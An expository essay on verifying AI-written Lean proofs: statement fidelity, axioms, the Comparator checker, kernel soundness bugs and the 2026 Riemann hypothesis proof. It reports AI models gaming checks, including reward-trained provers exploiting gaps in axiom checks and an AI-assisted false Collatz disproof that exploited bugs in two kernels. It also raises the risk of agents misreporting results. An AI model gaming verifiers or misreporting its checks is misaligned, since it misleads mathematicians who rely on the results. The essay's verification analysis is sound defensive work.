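Long definitions make a formal statement much harder to read. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. The definitions needed for the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written Lean. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and he regards the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement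 is right.

A verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups is reasonable evidence against some mistakes in its definitions. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and so unprovable. But if a definition included the real group and also groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake.

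Checking translations with other AI systems has a poor record in at least one large project. In spring 2026 a group at Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. The group had checked that the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the files. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which the project claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the system's proofs in algebraic geometry covered exactly the material already in Mathlib. These are comments on individual books, not a systematic count, but the files had passed both Lean and an automatic check of meaning.

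Formal statements of famous conjectures are the easiest to check, because many people can scrutinise one statement and everyone can reuse it. In Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Timothy Chow contrasts this with a theorem from an ordinary preprint, where an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the text, even if the author cooperated. Most of the October results are like the preprint theorem, because there are hundreds of different statements and few readers for each.

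### Does the code compile?

A reader who hasn't compiled the code, and doesn't know anyone who has, is relying on the company's word that the kernel accepted it.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Buzzard to look at it. The proof has 13 million lines, and Anthropic's system wrote it in 11 days. For comparison, Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts Mathlib at 2.5 million lines, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packings at about 500,000 lines and 20 work-years.

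Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because compiling a Lean file can run programs inside it and AI-written code could in theory delete files. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that no claims about the proof were possible until the code compiled, and the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which compiled it. Although anyone can in principle check a formal proof, very few people own a computer that could check this one.

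A proof may also check in one version of Lean and fail in another. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind one small website. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release. The older release still accepts them, so the proofs aren't refuted, but without the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs, a proof may be impossible to check a few years later. The audit also found 13 places where the site's text claimed more than the files prove. Both problems are easy to fix in 26 files, but fixing them in a release of hundreds of papers would take far more work.

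### Does it prove the theorem from the standard axioms?

Code that compiles can still contain `sorry` or extra axioms, and the basic test for both is `#print axioms`.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) shows why a successful check needs auditing. The security company found that a text-handling function gave one result in Lean's ordinary evaluator and another in compiled code, and used this contradiction to write a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor showed blue check marks beside the proof, but `#print axioms` listed one axiom beyond the standard three. The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code, and the extra axiom records that the proof trusts the compiler. The kernel was not at fault. The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining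 mismatch within five days.

An extra axiom in a proof calls for a closer look, but it doesn't necessarily mean there is a mistake. The company Harmonic used `native_decide`, which adds an axiom, in its Lean proofs for the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine.

The test would also have caught some of the invalid proofs that a reader noticed in the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper in April 2025. Because of a bug in an old version of Lean, a proof could contain `sorry` without causing the usual warning, so the system had received credit for incomplete proofs.

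The axioms a theorem depends on can change between Lean versions even if the file doesn't. One short theorem in the Artificial Wasteland audit used two of the three standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0, because the newer version found a different proof of a small fact the theorem relied on. The theorem means the same in both versions, so the sensible test is whether every axiom is on a permitted list, not whether the axioms match those from an earlier check.

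`#print axioms` was designed for people who make honest mistakes. A model that training rewards for passing a check may learn to exploit gaps in the check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends the stricter checker Comparator for them. According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, it works like this:

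1. Someone the reader trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem statement with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The prover supplies a solution file, which contains the same theorem with a real proof.
3. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the result as data.
4. It confirms that the statement, and every definition the statement uses, is identical in both files.
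5. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It sends the exported proof to the kernel again and, if the user wishes, to a second kernel written by other people.

This protects against a solution file that quietly changes a definition, because step 4 compares the definitions as well as the theorem's wording. The guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works, and nobody has already compiled the solution on the same system, since compiling it could have tampered with the challenge.

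Comparator doesn't check whether the challenge file states the right theorem. If the challenge contained the faulty definition of a perfect number, a correct solution would still pass every step. The Lean file for the Lech paper is among the Comparator challenges that OpenAI published, so a solution can pass and still prove only Corollary 5.4.

Some challenges leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, and the documentation requires another verifier, possibly a person, for all of them. A challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to a blank, which the solver should fill with "true" or "false". A solver could instead fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and give a valid proof without answering the question. Hirtz and colleagues had the same difficulty with competition problems that ask the solver to find something.

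Some people outside the companies have started to run these tests on others' work. *Updates* (2026) describes a public registry that rechecks AI-written formalizations with Comparator and the older SafeVerify, partly because many of the scientists who produce these formalizations are new to Lean and may trust any proof that compiles.

### Is the written proof the one that Lean checked?

A paper and its Lean code can pass all of these tests even when the proof in the paper is wrong, as Le Duc and Liberti noted of their own protocol. A model does not have to follow the paper's argument when it writes the Lean proof.

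In their first example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. The factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 while the expression equals 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. They asked the model to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took this result as a check of the original argument would wrongly conclude that the argument was correct.

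They then looked for the same effect in the most famous Lean-checked result of the autumn. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks, roughly, whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it doesn't have to. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest moving, and the flow breaks down after a finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that this settles statements C and D of the official problem, which allow such a force. The proof doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

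According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes on a weblog, the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started and used about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The public repository describes the code as formalizations of the results in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the two in detail and found places where they differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation *N*φ = *F* on a torus, a square with opposite edges joined. Here *F* is a known smooth function, *N* takes the derivative in one fixed direction, and the task is to bound the solution φ. Write ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest value that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches. The paper and the code then give these bounds, where *C* and *K* are constants that depend on *m*:

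- In the paper, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ *C*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄.
- In the Lean code, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ *K*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅.

The bound in the Lean code is weaker than the paper's because it needs control of one more derivative of *F*. The paper's argument splits *F* into waves whose frequencies *k* are pairs of whole numbers. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency *k* has a height of at most about 1/|*k*|^(*m* + 4). Solving the equation can multiply this height by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by |*k*|ᵐ, which leaves 1/|*k*|³. There are roughly *r* frequencies at distance *r* from zero, so the heights add up to roughly the sum of *r*/*r*³ = 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that requires 1/|*k*|⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

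Both arguments appear to work, and the weaker bound was evidently enough for the main theorem, since the Lean proof is complete. But a mathematician who uses the lemma elsewhere and cites the four-derivative bound, believing that Lean has checked it, is relying on the written proof.

In the other detailed example, the Lean code changes the argument as well as the bound. To show that two solutions of the equations are the same, the paper bounds a term that involves the difference between their pressures. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between their velocities in a large region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, because the code uses different inequalities. Neither bound can easily replace the other. The Lean bound is better in one respect, since it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at "almost every" moment, which allows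 negligible exceptions.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct, and that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean proof still establishes the formal theorem, even if the paper contains mistakes. If the formal statement matches statement C and the kernel is sound, a smooth forced flow can break down.

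Such differences arise because the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, using the written proof only as a guide. If a step in the paper is wrong, the model has to find another way, and if a step is correct but awkward in Lean, it will probably look for an easier one. A model can also help find the differences. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which part of the paper worried them, it described each of the two discrepancies in a little over three minutes. Confirming them by hand was delicate and took much longer.

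### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit, which they illustrate with a definition that might not define anything. Let *p* be a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, let *N* be the smallest *n* for which the equation *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and let *r* = 1/(*N* + 1). A textbook might call it obvious that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if *N* exists.

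Sometimes no *n* qualifies. If *p* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, for example, every *n* has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0. A natural translation into Lean uses a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers. Lean functions must return something for every input, and this one returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore takes *N* to be 0 and *r* to be 1, and the kernel accepts the theorem, which in this case amounts to 4 = 1 + 2 + 1. The formal theorem is true, but it is about a number the textbook never defined.

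A translator that is always faithful would have to recognise every such case. This would be difficult even with a device that could determine whether any given program eventually stops, which no real program can do. For a single *n*, a program can try all possible values of *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and stop if it finds a solution, so the device could determine whether that *n* has one. We could then check *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If some *n* had no solution, we would eventually reach it, but if every *n* had one, we would go on forever without finding out.

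The theorem shows that, for polynomials with at least nine unknowns besides *n*, no program can decide in every case whether *N* exists, even with the help of the device. In this sense, faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, the question of which programs stop. For more complicated definitions of the same kind, even a stronger device that decides whether programs using the first one stop is not enough, and the same holds for any finite number of such steps. Bastounis and colleagues summarise this by calling translation "harder than any computational problem".

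The theorem is narrower than that phrase may suggest. It rules out a program that gives a correct answer for every polynomial in an infinite family, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence in a textbook is untranslatable, and people have no general method for these cases either. A cautious translator could also avoid the false translation above by using `Nat.find`, another smallest-member function in Mathlib, which requires a proof that the set is not empty. The translator would either prove that *N* exists or give up, so it would leave some sound definitions untranslated.

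Proof search has a similar limit, since no program can decide which statements are provable, but provers are still useful. Measured mistakes, like those in *Beyond Compilation*, are therefore a stronger practical reason to distrust translations than the theorem is. The polynomial example does show a weakness in systems that revise a translation until Lean accepts it, because a default value such as 0 can make a meaningless definition compile.

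### Does the proof depend on a fault in the kernel?

The last test is to check the proof with a different, independently written kernel. In the summer of 2026, a soundness bug in Lean's own kernel showed why this is worth doing. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the bug.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, which meant that the kernel would accept a proof of anything. The Lean team posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and new releases followed.

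The fault concerned inductive types, which Lean defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. These definitions can be nested, as in a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts a nested definition into an auxiliary type, and this conversion sometimes dropped an expression before the kernel had checked it, so an invalid expression in that position could be accepted without a type check.

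This was a bug in the program, not in Lean's logic. Only code that sends a definition directly to the kernel could exploit it. Ordinary Lean code first goes through a front end that checks the same expression and rejects it, so proofs written that way were not at risk. Some people suggested restricting what code can send to the kernel, but De Moura rejects this because the kernel has to be safe even when everything around it is hostile, and an attacker could bypass the front end anyway.

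The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel for Lean. Nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug. The disproof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the position that the official kernel didn't check. The newest version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof, because its developers had already fixed that bug. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because models are now strong enough to find them.

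Independent kernels help because a bogus proof gets through only if all of them accept it. If each of two kernels wrongly accepted one bogus proof in a million, and their faults were unrelated, both would accept the same one only once in 10¹² cases. The Collatz episode shows why the real protection is weaker. A model that searches for a proof both kernels accept may find one that exploits both faults, which proofs produced at random would rarely do. Kernels can also share faults. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works, provided that users keep both up to date.

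The Lean team has since tightened several parts of the process. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the official kernel and found more programming mistakes. The team fixed them all, and nanoda had caught every one. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares the available kernels on valid and invalid proofs, ranks them primarily by how few invalid proofs they accept. This is the right priority for someone filtering thousands of machine-written proofs, because wrongly rejecting a valid proof only means making another attempt.

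*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass Comparator, and experienced Lean users discussing it will take at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. The flaw could be in Lean or in the formal statement.

Readers of the *Computational Complexity* blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) disagreed about whether a wrong statement or a bug in Lean is more likely. One had gathered from better-informed people that bugs in Lean seem to cause false proofs only in examples designed to exploit them, so a wrong statement is the greater danger. Another thought that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might well find a bug to exploit. The audits support the first reader on frequency, since they have found dozens of statements that don't match the text, while kernel faults have been few. But the Collatz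 disproof came out of work with an AI model, so the second reader's worry is reasonable too.

### Hales on whether Lean is reliable

Most mathematicians learn that mathematics rests on set theory, but Lean is based on type theory, and some wonder whether it is as safe. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture and led its formalization, answered this more basic doubt in October.

Hales explains that set theory and type theory were both responses to the same crisis. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Set theory avoids the contradiction with axioms that don't allow such a set, while type theory makes it ungrammatical to ask whether a set is a member of itself.

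The two foundations can also be translated into each other. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that expresses the usual axioms of set theory in the kind of type theory Lean uses. The paper also expresses a version of that type theory in set theory with extra axioms about very large sets called inaccessible cardinals, so a contradiction in that version would give one in the extended set theory. Mathematicians can't prove either system consistent without assuming something stronger, but someone who already accepts set theory with those extra axioms has no special reason to distrust type theory.

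This is a good answer to doubts about the logic, but it doesn't establish whether the kernel implements that logic correctly, and the July 2026 bug was an implementation error. The most direct remedy is to prove in Lean that the kernel follows the rules, which Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project is attempting. Its consistency proof didn't yet cover inductive types at the time of de Moura's postmortem, and de Moura expects that the project would have found the July bug when it tried to complete that part.

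## The Riemann hypothesis proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, eight days after Buzzard published the four questions, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, so people know that the theorem is true. But no human has read through the code, as *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) points out, and people cannot yet explain why the theorem is true.

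### The hypothesis in plain words

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregular the primes can be. Number theorists have a smooth estimate of how many primes lie below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that its error is never much more than √*x*. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies an error of at most about 550.

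The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's October theorem had shown only that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), thousands of published results assumed the hypothesis and now hold without that assumption.

### From download to certificate

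Outsiders began by compiling the code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT did so first and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon second, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged these results on the day of the release:

| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
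| Compile all 175,187 files | 16:43 | no errors |
| Lean's kernel rechecks every file | about 18:17 | accepted all |
| nanoda checks the exported proof | 19:05 | accepted, after 28 minutes |
| con-leche checks the exported proof | 21:19 | accepted, after 3 minutes |
| con-leche compares the five main theorems with a separate statement file | 21:19 | all five match |
| lean4lean checks every file | about 21:55 | accepted all, five of them only with a higher step limit |

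The code uses only the three standard axioms. To check which theorems it proves, volunteers wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proofs. Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode each confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is the one in that file. Sutherland also found that the Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed the definition of the zeta function that the theorem uses.

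The independent checkers then worked on an export, a copy of the finished proof as about 62 gigabytes of plain data, which cannot run code on the computer that checks it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export, so a verdict on one copy applies to all.

Con-leche is a new kind of checker, because it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is sound. Its author, Joachim Breitner, began experimenting at the end of July, when people were finding bugs in Lean's kernels. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a first attempt that justified every step of a proof in set theory while checking it, which was too slow to be practical. The finished checker checks the whole Riemann proof in less than four minutes on a large machine.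 Its proof of correctness rules out the kind of bug that let the fake Collatz disproof through.

Breitner, who works on the checkers, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. This is useful evidence, but an exploit could have gone unnoticed.

Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one type of definition in it. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, but Maier still counted that run as unfinished on the morning of 22 November. This discrepancy matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every file individually and no checker had rejected anything.

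Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose model wrote the proof. An agent could misreport a result, but Sutherland published the files, logs and commands. Anyone can run con-leche on the export with about 50 gigabytes of memory, much less than the 500 gigabytes on the machine Buzzard borrowed to compile the Fermat proof.

### A statement older than the proof

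Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described more than a year before the proof. With the exceptional zeros −2, −4, −6, … defined separately, it amounts to this:

```
def IsTrivialZero (z : ℂ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)

def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → ¬ IsTrivialZero s → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
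```

In words, if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The formula has *k* + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is a precaution, because zeta has no value at 1 and Lean assigns it an arbitrary one.

Without the first exception, the statement would have been false, since zeta is zero at −2, so Claude could never have proved it. A mistake inside the definition of `riemannZeta` would be more dangerous, because a reader of these lines wouldn't see it. But Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for instance, that infinitely many primes end in 7. That proof relies on the same family of functions, so a wrong definition would probably have made it fail.

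There is also a way to avoid zeta altogether. Maier reports that volunteers combined the new proof with an earlier formalization to derive Robin's inequality, and that the result passed a full Comparator run. The inequality states that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than

*e*^γ · *n* · ln(ln *n*),

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. At 5,040 itself the divisors add up to 19,344 and the formula gives about 19,237, so the inequality fails there. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that it never fails again. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can check this statement instead, which needs only divisors, logarithms and γ.

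Unlike most of the formal statements in the October release, this one was public, short and independent of the prover, so Claude could not adjust it to suit a proof.

### What the checks cover for the generalized version

Dirichlet *L*-functions resemble zeta but have numerators that repeat in a cycle, as in

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ….

The repeating pattern is called a character. The version of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge's code proves makes the same claim about all these functions as the original makes about zeta.

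The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. The code proves four further theorems, which the compilers and kernels also accepted, but people needed to check their statements more closely. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the three statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions come from the release itself, not from Mathlib. The matching tools could therefore confirm that the code proves those statements, but people had to judge whether they were the right ones.

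The main one, as *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* puts it in words, concerns zeros with a real part strictly between 0 and 1, and gives all of them real part 1/2. The word "strictly" is essential. Take the *L*-function that keeps only the odd terms of zeta:

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) ζ(*s*).

The factor in brackets is zero whenever *s* is an integer multiple of 2π*i*/ln 2 (about 9.06*i*), which gives infinitely many zeros with real part 0. A statement of the Riemann hypothesis that included these zeros would be false.

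That example comes from a character whose *L*-function is just zeta with some terms removed. Mathematicians often restrict the hypothesis to primitive characters, which don't arise from a shorter cycle. Artificial Wasteland shows that the strict inequality is still necessary for these characters, because some of their *L*-functions have zeros at *s* = 0. For example, the *L*-function for the cycle 1, −1, −1, 1, 0 equals −(1 − 2 − 3 + 4)/5 = 0 at *s* = 0.

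Some mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much wider families of functions. Sutherland and Maier both stress that the code doesn't cover those.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

According to *Quanta Magazine*, as cited by Torres, OpenAI got most of its October results from one prompt to one agent, whereas a professional number theorist guided Claude through months of repeated work to produce the Riemann proof. Maier reports that Alpöge's four-page note gives a timeline for this argument from 6 October to 16 November, so the final stretch took about six weeks.

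Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which somebody asked Claude, without guidance, to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't, but the attempt produced a result about the zeros of the zeta function. Comparing this attempt with the later, guided one doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, because the model may also have improved in between.

According to Maier, the argument derives from a method that Stepanov used for a similar hypothesis about equations in finite number systems. The method limits how many solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution counts as 5 zeros, there are at most 20 solutions. More repetitions at the same degree give a tighter limit.

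Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating them using a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. If the sum over primes runs up to *x*, the chain has about √*x* links.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the whole proof into three stages:

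1. Arithmetic, including the theta lifts, gives an upper bound of only slightly more than √*x* for certain weighted sums over primes. The bound holds throughout arbitrarily late ranges, each running from some large *Y* to *Y*^(3/2).
2. A zero with real part *b* above 1/2 would add a wave of height about *x*^*b* to these sums. The wave would rise above the bound somewhere in a late enough range, so no such zero exists. An upper bound is enough, because a wave that falls also rises.
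3. The zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so there are none with real part below 1/2 either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage.

As evidence of what a model can do with a problem, the October release gives a rough yield, while the Riemann proof is a single success on a problem that Alpöge had chosen, with an expert correcting the direction along the way. The proof shows that such a collaboration can solve an extremely hard problem, but there is no list of similar attempts from which to calculate a success rate, and it doesn't show how Claude would have done alone.

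### Three proofs to set beside it

The code for the Fermat proof that Anthropic announced in September is similar in size, at over 13.4 million lines. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code passed Comparator and took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. The proof follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's original proof.

It is enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 4 and the odd primes, because a solution with exponent 6, for example, is also a solution with exponent 3 (*a*⁶ is the cube of *a*²). Anthropic's argument works only for primes from 17 upwards, but an earlier formalization by other people had already covered 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

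Buzzard was 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem before it was formalized, and he thinks the formalization teaches mathematicians essentially nothing about it. It is valuable as evidence that AI can formalize thousands of pages of literature very quickly. Anyone who wants to know why the theorem is true can read the 1995 account. The Riemann code is only about a quarter longer than the Fermat code, but no comparable account of the Riemann proof existed when the code came out.

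A machine-made proof can be short. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026) reported that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that transform vectors while preserving sums and multiples. An invariant subspace is a smaller space that the operator maps into itself. Every operator on complex vectors with finitely many entries (at least two) has one.

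The question is harder when vectors have infinitely many entries. Some operators still have a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. For example, the operator that turns (*a*, *b*, *c*, …) into (0, *a*, *b*, …) sends every sequence that begins with 0 to another that begins with 0. The paper constructs an operator on the standard infinite-dimensional space whose only closed invariant subspaces are the two trivial ones, the zero vector alone and the whole space. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers, so specialists can both read the proof and check it mechanically.

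The third comparison is a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day of Alpöge's release. Torres reports that Vakil had planned to post it a year later and that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument, which they had found with the help of different AI models.

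Language models make mistakes when they grade proofs, so reports like these need checking, and they don't establish that the problems are fatal. But Masullo also says the draft is far from ready, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Readers can follow the draft's reasoning and perhaps rescue parts of it, but they can't be sure that it works, whereas they can be sure that Alpöge's code works but can't follow its reasoning.

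### How far people have digested it

On the day of the release, Tao (2026) listed three new results, from most to least "digested", in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All three involved Alpöge and heavy use of AI, and all had Lean proofs.

The best understood of these proofs shows that an ideal fluid without viscosity, described by the Euler equations, can develop infinite speeds in a finite time with no outside force. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a version that people can read.

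The next result reaches the same conclusion for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, without the outside force that OpenAI's September proof needed. Tao considers the paper by Alpöge and Buckmaster technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, though it still needs a proper write-up. They first compute an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. If each repetition is half the size of the last, the speeds double and each round takes a quarter as long. Rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/16, … seconds add up to 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without limit as that time approaches.

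The Riemann proof comes last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it but noted that they could at least ask its human author. In September, the blog Computational Complexity had observed that mathematicians were starting to use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up properly. Alpöge went further by releasing the proof without a write-up.

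Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a prose version at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge's note had said over 250,000, a figure Alpöge admitted a few days later was a joke. Alpöge also guessed that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary. Reading the Lean code instead would take one person about 14 years, at ten lines a minute and 2,000 hours a year. The code has no comments, and even sorting it by subject is difficult. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map, used a program trained to guess each file's area of mathematics, and the program agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time.

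People have made quick progress on shorter accounts. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) had posted a 164-page guide by 21 November and a 265-page version a day later, written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, but doesn't prove any of them outright.

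A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that builds on Rubinstein's guide and on a simplification by Sernau. The derivation needs only an upper bound on the average of the prime sum over the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256, ...). Holtz leaves out the derivation of one arithmetic bound.

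Both accounts leave the arithmetic, the hard first stage of the argument, unproved. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that two kernels separately checked the step from the upper bound to the hypothesis. A mathematician can therefore study how the bound excludes zeros off the critical line and rely on Lean for the bound. The prose accounts still need human referees, because the kernels checked only Alpöge's code.

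## What mathematicians report about reading, credit and value

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had read it, and specialists may need years to read the October manuscripts. Mathematicians have described how this affects their work in essays, interviews, position papers and institutional statements. These sources show what some mathematicians experience and argue, but not how common each view is, because people with strong feelings are the most likely to write.

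The only survey with reported figures comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies. In September 2026 the group asked how AI labs should release mathematical results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that a clear plurality supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and respondents chose to reply, so the survey is weak evidence about the whole profession.

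### Proof as a social process

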